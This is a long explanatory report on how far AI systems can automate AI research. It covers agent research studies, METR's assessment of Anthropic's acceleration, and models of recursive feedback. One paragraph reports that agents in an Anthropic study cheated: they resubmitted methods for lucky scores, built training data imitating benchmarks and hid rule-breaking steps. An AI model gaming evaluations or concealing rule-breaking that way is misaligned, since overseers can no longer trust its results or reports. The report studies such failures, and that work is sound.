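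AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they had the resources to change their approach and finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent. But Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers had good judgement, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about these two papers.

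A rerun of the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, produced similar failures. This agent did find a real dataset with a suitable shift, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing its chosen solution properly.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report failure. The researchers disagree about the cause of the failures. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or a habit of getting stuck on one view. But originality was the highest or joint-highest of the four detailed scores for each paper,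 so a shortage of new ideas does not seem to have been the only problem or the worst one.

Trehan and Chopra had seen failures of both taste and execution in four earlier projects. Their system generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers, and people helped choose which to pursue. One idea was to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a method for searching through possible actions. When training reached a time limit after 1% of its steps, the agent substituted a simpler standard method, which got the program working but no longer tested the original idea.

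The same project planned only one training run, so it could not have distinguished a real effect from chance. In another case, the system tested a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below the established level. A good researcher would have fixed the baseline first, because any comparison with it was meaningless.

Three of the four projects failed. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The paper explained why a method for detecting harmful requests breaks down. The human reviewer found it technically sound but noted that the method came from work on another problem and that the paper's originality lay mainly in showing the method's limits. People had selected the idea and helped edit the paper, so its acceptance is not evidence of fully autonomous research.

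### Anthropic's automated researchers

Agents have done much better when people supply both the problem and a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Anthropic project by Wen and colleagues on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a stronger model with guidance from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI more capable than themselves. Several agents worked in parallel to find better training methods, and were scored on the stronger model's performance. Wen and colleagues reported that the agents outperformed a limited human baseline.

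In a later Anthropic project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) covered more problems: ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of users and invented facts. For each one they selected a small model to improve and three to five benchmarks. Five agents running on Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor and shared the results.

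The score for a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

*c* = (*trained* − *untrained*) / (1 − *untrained*)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, *c* is 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of *c* across benchmarks, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃. Values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give about 0.43. If a method fails to improve the model on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero, however much it helps on the others. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

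For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues implemented each method and trained the model with it three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from their results and the researchers could not. The scoring made this a serious disadvantage for the researchers. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. A researcher who had seen a method fail on one benchmark might have been able to fix it.

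The agents also benefited from luck, because their result was the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and chance typically moved each score up or down by 0.03, the highest score would be expected to be about 0.08 above their true value. Luck does not explain the whole result, because on all ten problems the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models.

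In another test, 30 new runs began with a human idea, and in 30 the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not help. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but this applies only to guidance about methods, because people had already decided which behaviours to reduce and how to measure them. The agents could also abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, and both groups read the same earlier research.

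The variety of the agents' ideas stayed about the same or fell slightly while their scores rose, and the agents did no better on problems where they explored more widely. Refining a few familiar kinds of method may be enough when agents have a good score to follow. The study did not require the winning methods to be new to the field.

Chen and colleagues also detected and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, while others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules.

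*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why success on these problems may not extend to alignment research as a whole. Much of that research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents and people could miss the same errors and become confident that an unsafe system was safe. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems where existing benchmarks reduce this danger.

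### Proposing, choosing or executing

The clearest comparison comes from the research with Opus 4.8, which succeeded in the Anthropic project and failed in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. In both, the model could propose plausible methods and carry them out. The Anthropic project used benchmarks to determine which methods to keep. In the Kirgis study, the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as good evidence and when to start again, and they did this badly. Choosing which methods to pursue therefore looks like the weakest step for models of mid-2026.

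Other differences between the studies could explain part of the gap. Anthropic's agents made about 150 scored attempts at each problem and competed with ideas developed in at most eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues judged each paper by the standard of a top conference, using reviewers who had spent months on the same question. The Anthropic result might have looked less impressive against researchers who had months to refine their methods.

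Proposing ideas is not a solved problem either. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". It seems easier for AI to produce a sensible first idea than a better one after the first has failed. Si's earlier agent also ran out of distinct ideas quickly, and the later reinforcement learning made this worse.

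AI systems have become better at carrying out research ideas, but faulty code can still distort a test of those ideas. In Si and colleagues' 2026 work, 84% of Sonnet 4.5's ideas for the maths problem ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it. An automatic system would have given many of those ideas a zero because of faulty code.

The age of the models limits what each study can say about current AI:

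| Study | AI models | Who set the problem | What judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The researchers | Experts reading proposals |
| Si and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the 2024 ideas | The researchers | Experts reading finished papers |
| Trehan and Chopra, January 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | The AI, with people selecting | The researchers, then AI and human reviewers |
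| Si and colleagues, January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GPT-5, Qwen3-30B | The researchers | Automatic tests |
| Kirgis and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Authors of unpublished papers | The same authors |
| Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | The researchers | Benchmarks |

The AI's ideas lost their lead in the 2025 study, but this may reflect the limits of Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than those of later models. Some of the coding failures that Trehan and Chopra describe may also be out of date, since Opus 4.8 handled long engineering projects well a few months later. Poor choice of experiments has lasted longer, since it appears in both Trehan and Chopra's projects and those of Kirgis and colleagues. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra.

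Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI will become very good at narrow optimisation without becoming equally good at every kind of research. The two results for Opus 4.8 fit this pattern. How much this would slow AI development depends on how much of the work at AI companies already has a usable score, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. They plan to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

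## How AI has sped up research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies do most of their research in private, so public experiments can't show how much of that research AI can already do. The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that most of the extra speed probably comes from AI.

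### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

The newsletter thezvi reproduces METR's list of what it had access to. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents and surveys of staff. METR also held about 15 interviews and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

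METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might help other companies go faster, but he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

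Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the question. METR says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The doubling is the view of most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project.

Anthropic's published claims had been lower than METR's, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public and so might have wanted to look fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private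 indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

### Measuring the pace

METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks and compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

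The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. It uses item response theory, a method that also serves to compare students who have sat different exams. In a standard form of the theory,

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

where *θ* is the model's capability, *d* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *a* is how sharply results rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. Because the method estimates capabilities and difficulties together, it can place a model on the scale even if the model has taken only some of the tests.

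According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combined its results with Epoch's public ones, but few results connect the two sets, so the internal and public scores are not directly comparable. To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first.

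For example, if scores rose by 12 points a year before the meeting point and 23 points a year after it, the ratio would be 23/12, or about 1.9. METR estimates the same ratio for Anthropic since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, Anthropic makes about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it previously made in two.

The second line is based on only a year of data, so a few models can change the result a lot. In the example, a final score three points lower would reduce the ratio to 20/12, or 1.7. The real estimate moved by about that much when new models were included. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased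 models between July and October. People who follow only public releases could reasonably have seen one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and no lasting change of pace.

The ratio depends just as much on the earlier slope. In the example, if progress before October 2025 had really been 15 points a year and earlier tests had missed some of it, the ratio would be only 1.5. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

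Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. The low end of that range falls below the confidence interval, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offers two explanations for why this is lower than the estimate for Anthropic's models alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the 1.4 could be the misleading figure.

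The index also leaves out much of what people want from AI. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to "messy" ones. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be graded, so models may well improve faster on those than on open-ended research, which Opus 4.8 did badly in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

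METR also says its estimate may be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful models had become in practice.

### More compute or more AI

METR had not expected much acceleration. Ideas tend to get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on ever larger training runs, so doubling the pace would normally require a large increase in some other input.

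One plausible explanation for the jump at Mythos Preview was that Anthropic had simply begun to increase its training compute faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If its compute was above trend, progress might slow again with later models. Outsiders had no reliable figures to check whether it was.

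METR did have figures for training compute, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have contributed to progress. If it had quadrupled every year both before and after October 2025, it would have helped by about the same amount in each period, so it could not explain why the second line is steeper.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace and the 80% refers to the extra speed, then without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

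One of those causes may be experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to try out methods. METR's finding about training compute does not rule it out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reasons that if AI let Anthropic's researchers do more, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more computers to test the results. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt:

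software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is experimental compute. If both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. In that case AI labour would account for 0.46 of the extra speed, and the rest would depend on the extra computers. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%, and says that this does not depend on the exact equation.

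His estimate and METR's partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI set off the whole increase. But AI could not have produced the whole increase with the old computers. The second fact matters more for judging whether AI progress could keep accelerating on its own or whether limits on computing power would slow it.

### What staff report about themselves

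Anthropic's employees give much higher numbers. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and because making each person faster does not speed up a company by the same factor. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about another survey, asking what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

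If AI makes half the work on a project 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Someone who works only on the faster half could therefore truthfully report a twelvefold gain at a company that is only twice as fast. Similarly, AlphaEvolve made a kernel much faster but barely shortened Gemini's training.

Greenblatt's equation implies that, with experimental compute fixed, research labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace of software progress. A twelvefold rise would make progress almost four times as fast, well above METR's estimate. Either the employees are overestimating, or their answers describe only part of the work. The interviews and polls are consistent with a doubling, as METR says, but also with several other figures.

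### What the companies count

The companies' own measures mostly concern execution. Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in the years before coding agents, with each engineer directing and reviewing the work. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

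Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concluded from the figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could produce (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions or his conclusion.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs fixed amounts of both. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code means that the other work limited researchers less than this example assumes, or that much of the extra code would not have been worth writing by hand. One reader of Kwa's note described the second possibility in product development, where AI lets people test more ideas with less effort but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

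Two of Anthropic's other tests are closer to research. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test, each new model must make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The model has to propose changes, choose among them and carry them out, but people picked the problem and success is measured by how fast the code runs, as with AlphaEvolve's kernel. The result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster. All these numbers come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has audited them.

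In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced a broader index. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task presumably involves some choices about how to do it, so the index may count more than execution. But it measures the share of work, which can differ greatly from the share of progress. For example, Claude could lead a hundred small experiments while a person made the most important decision. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

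Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data is little to base this projection on. Companies are likely to hand over the easiest work first, so AI's share of the work could rise quickly and then slow once the remaining tasks need judgement.

Also in September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. The claim covers execution and the smaller choices within a task. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. METR's assessment covers only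 Anthropic, so OpenAI's claim rests on its own measurements. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

| Company measure | Latest figure | Steps of research it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80%, May 2026 | Execution |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 times the earlier rate, second quarter of 2026 | Execution |
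| Speeding up training code | About 52 times, April 2026 | Proposing, choosing and executing changes to a set problem |
| Work that Claude "leads" | 26%, August 2026 | Mostly execution, probably with some choosing and evaluating |
| OpenAI's research intern | Tasks of a few days, September 2026 | Execution, with choices inside a task that people define |

None of these measures counts how many new research ideas came from AI, or how many of those worked.

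The writer Ramez Naam doubts that the companies' gains are significant. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, from September 2026, he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's report does not refute this reading, because it covers a different company and its benchmark evidence comes from well-specified tasks. Models could keep improving at such tasks without improving at real research.

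Naam had also questioned Mythos Preview's score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* mentions that he used a Claude model to make the score comparable with public ones, since Anthropic may tune its models more to its internal benchmarks than to Epoch's. METR answers this doubt only in part. It had Anthropic's data and tried several ways of analysing them, nearly all of which should be more reliable than an outsider's conversion. But its main estimate still uses an index built mostly from Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is compatible with Naam's doubt.

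### Who supplied the ideas

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. According to McCandlish, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The pace of research has roughly doubled, but people still set its direction.

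This could happen without AI having any research ideas. Suppose a team has a list of 100 ideas, can test 20 a year, and finds that one in ten works. It gets two improvements a year. If AI lets the team test 40, and the later ideas are as good as the earlier ones, it gets four. But researchers try to test their best ideas first. If only one of the second 20 works, the team gets three improvements, so twice as many tests make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The better researchers are at picking ideas, the sooner they are left with weaker ones to test.

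Some of the ideas may still have come from AI, because "assistance" can include suggesting an experiment in conversation. If a researcher asked Claude for ten suggestions, combined two and changed the result, no record would show clearly whose idea it was.

Other AI companies also leave this information out. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, looked at what AI companies disclose about AI's part in their research. It found no systematic reporting of how far improvements in models trace to AI-generated ideas, how much research the companies have automated, or how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs. Anthropic's index partly fills the gap on automation, but it is one company's estimate and doesn't measure the contribution of AI-generated ideas.

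Sarma and colleagues also found that no system the companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That fits what METR heard in its interviews, but the finding covers only disclosed systems, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret.

Better records of AI's contribution seem possible. The data METR lists having seen includes which staff members were credited with progress, so Anthropic already keeps some record of who contributed what. A similar record for AI could show who first proposed each method that went into a model, who chose to test it and who ran the test. It would be imperfect, because ideas have mixed origins, but much more informative than counting lines of code. Anthropic may not want to publish it, since it chose not to disclose exactly what is driving the speed-up.

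METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. A shortage of good ideas should show up as a bottleneck in algorithmic progress. METR is not confident in the finding, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and the detailed analysis is among the evidence that Anthropic removed. The finding is a reason to doubt that Anthropic is about to run out of ideas, but it is weak evidence about who will have to supply them.

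### How the definitions apply

Anthropic clearly has the feedback loop that the broadest definition requires, since Claude helps build later versions of Claude. The company now has better AI and makes a comparable improvement in about half the time. If METR is right about the cause, this is also good evidence of one round of recursive gain in Sunehag's sense, where the system is Anthropic's staff and models together. However, the company may be using much more computation for each improvement.

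The stricter definitions of recursive self-improvement have not yet been met. People still direct the work at Anthropic, while its own definition requires full autonomy and Socher's requires the whole research process, including the ideas, to be automatic. Nobody has reported a Claude model rewriting its own workings in the way Lermen describes.

Anthropic's safety policy has another standard, "dramatically accelerated progress", which depends on speed and cause instead of autonomy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the work, and not to more compute or other inputs, but AI doesn't need to supply any of the ideas.

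In a filing for its share sale in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on the public version, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the hidden evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed their early warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

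Cotra's reading is uncertain for two reasons. The threshold refers to the *fastest* earlier rate, but METR measured against a period that may have been unusually slow. The condition about causes is also harder to meet if Tadepalli is right about experimental compute.

Clark's "prosaic" version of recursive self-improvement requires gains that compound, and there is little evidence of that so far. Two straight lines that meet at one date can show that progress became faster, but not that it keeps getting faster. METR says some growth rates have risen again recently and thinks AI's contribution has grown over time, both of which hint at compounding. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

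Anthropic is in roughly the same position as the invented laboratory when Model B arrived, before Model C showed that the gain had not compounded. Even if Anthropic's next models arrive faster still, that alone would not establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because the company is also adding outside inputs such as training compute.

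## Whether new ideas are the limiting step

Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, although people still choose the direction of the research. The case against this continuing is that progress in AI needs new ideas and AI can't supply good ones, so automating the rest of the work helps only until people run short of ideas to hand over.

A hypothetical project shows how the limit would work. A researcher spends two weeks choosing an idea and eight weeks writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. If AI makes everything after the choice ten times faster, the eight weeks become 0.8. The project then takes 2.8 weeks instead of ten, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. In general,

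speed-up = 1 / (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*s*)

where *c* is the share of time that goes into choosing and *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes. With *c* at 0.2, the speed-up can never exceed five, however large *s* is. Choosing used to take 20% of the project and now takes 71% of it.

Running more projects at once doesn't get around this limit. A researcher who hands over everything except choosing what to work on can start a project every two weeks instead of every ten, which is again five times as many. To go beyond that, the company needs more people who are good at choosing.

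But even modest help with choosing changes the result. If AI also halves the two weeks spent choosing, the project takes 1.8 weeks and runs 5.6 times as fast. An infinitely fast assistant that gave no help with choosing could not match that speed. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that AI can't come up with good ideas or recognise them.

### Creativity or validation

Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 said that AI lacks creativity, while two said that it lacks validation, the ability to tell good ideas from bad ones. These problems need different solutions. If a model writes a thousand ideas and three are excellent, it is creative enough, but the company can't use those three until someone finds them, and generating another thousand would only add to the sorting. Better sorting helps only if some of the ideas are excellent.

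One doctoral student said that research ideas have a "long tail", in which most are mediocre and a few matter a great deal. According to the student, even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few in advance, and models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional. This point about models applies best to pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting ordinary text. Reinforcement learning could in principle reward exceptional ideas, but the model that Si and colleagues trained this way ended up producing safe ones.

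Other interviewees saw less of an obstacle. A professor saw automated research as a huge search through the decisions that affect a model, and thought that with enough compute it could do the work of a doctoral student. A scientist at an AI company said models must first reach a "bootstrapping level", where they can judge and rank their own answers. Until recently they couldn't do this at all. The scientist expected that once they can, human time would no longer limit progress.

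Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Company researchers have seen earlier objections fail firsthand, but their employers profit from optimism. Academics said they work in a culture that rewards criticism. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the interviews are a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers hold each view.

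Forecasters of fast progress disagree about whether AI needs these abilities. Clark accepts that AI can't yet invent radical ideas and thinks it may not have to. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, assumes that AI will gain this ability. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the forecast depends on very strong coding agents becoming research agents that understand experiments better. If they don't, one of the forecast's main assumptions is wrong, but Clark could still be right.

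### Ways around a shortage

An AI with poor research taste can make up for it by testing more ideas, if tests are cheap. Suppose one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in a hundred of an AI's ideas does. If an experiment costs $10, a success costs $100 with the researcher's ideas and $1,000 with the AI's, and few companies would care about the difference. If an experiment costs $1 million, those costs rise to $10 million and $100 million.

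Karpathy's overnight agent worked under the first condition, but even there a search may use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model used in a public speed contest. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. Two METR researchers compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches but can't reach the higher ones.

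The result is direct evidence for a shortage of ideas, because the contest gives an immediate score and people were still finding improvements. But the evidence is thin, because the agents' curve comes from one run and the figure for human work from interviews with contributors.

Another reply is that progress needs few deep ideas, so people can go on supplying them. *From AGI to ASI* attributes past gains in efficiency largely to many incremental changes, with breakthroughs like the transformer playing a smaller part. Gundlach and colleagues credited the transformer with most of the gain, but on their account too, the field then relied on one idea for years. Reasoning models may be a similar case. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that on three of four measures, they brought a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed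 no acceleration. If one idea can speed up progress that much for years, people would need a new one only every few years.

The same findings show how much waiting for people to come up with new ideas would slow progress. An AI that could produce the next such idea would be far more valuable than one that could only refine the last. Epoch AI also warns that the faster trend may not come from any single idea, because several things changed within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

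People were still supplying important advances in 2026. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify behind the jump at Claude Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The people involved told the company in interviews that the weaker models of the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the advance was one deep idea or many small ones.

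The last reply is that AI may acquire taste. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's own comparison of its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. The Claude models of 2025 made the better decision 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The comparison doesn't show how the models would do on decisions whose results take months to arrive. Opus 4.8 later chose its experiments badly in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where nothing scored its work along the way. But the human standard isn't very high, since the experts in Si's studies were poor at predicting which proposals would succeed.

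### How strong the feedback has to be

The pace of progress depends on how much AI adds to research, which a yes-or-no answer about whether AI "has ideas" doesn't capture. Cunningham and colleagues built their model to measure that contribution, using two main quantities, algorithmic efficiency (*A*) and AI capabilities (*C*). Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find further improvements in algorithms. Past discoveries also affect later ones directly, by providing tools for new work or by using up the easiest improvements.

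The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. To get the strength of a loop, one multiplies the elasticities along it. If 1% better algorithms make models 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Adding the direct effect of past discoveries, say 0.2, gives a total of 0.8. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that this total exceeds one:

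(direct effect of *A* on its own improvement) + (effect of *A* on *C*) × (effect of *C* on improvement) > 1

The total matters because growth is relative. When algorithms are twice as good, the next 10% gain is twice as large in absolute terms, so the rate of improvement has to double just to keep growth steady. The table starts from growth of 10% a month, with human labour, training compute and other outside inputs fixed:

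| Total elasticity | Rate of improvement after *A* doubles | Monthly growth after *A* doubles | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 7% | Growth fizzles out |
| 1 | 2 times as high | 10% | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 14% | Self-sustaining acceleration |

To put real numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as a product of three terms:

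(return to research) × (effect of *C* on research effort) × (effect of *A* on *C*) > 1

Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

Measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the effect of algorithms on capabilities is about 6.5. The model treats better algorithms as equivalent to more training compute, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to an AI system's score, and tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

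Nobody has a good estimate for the remaining term, the rise in research effort for each extra ECI point, so the economists solve for the value it would need:

1 × 6.5 × *r* > 1, so *r* > 0.15

An extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. That gain would in time make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which would add about one more point (6.5 × 0.15), and that point would lead to another in the same way.

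The economists roughly estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. At 9%, each point leads to only about 0.6 of another.

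The true average may be lower than 9%, since staff probably overstated the fourfold gain, but recent points may have raised productivity more than earlier ones. In the staff polls that The Indian Express describes, the estimated gain from the best internal model was twice that from Claude Mythos 5. At the threshold of 15% a point, productivity doubles in five points. If fewer than five points separate the two models, the staff's answers, taken at face value, would put Anthropic over the threshold. But those answers are weak evidence, and a person's productivity is only one part of research effort, which also includes the computers that run the experiments.

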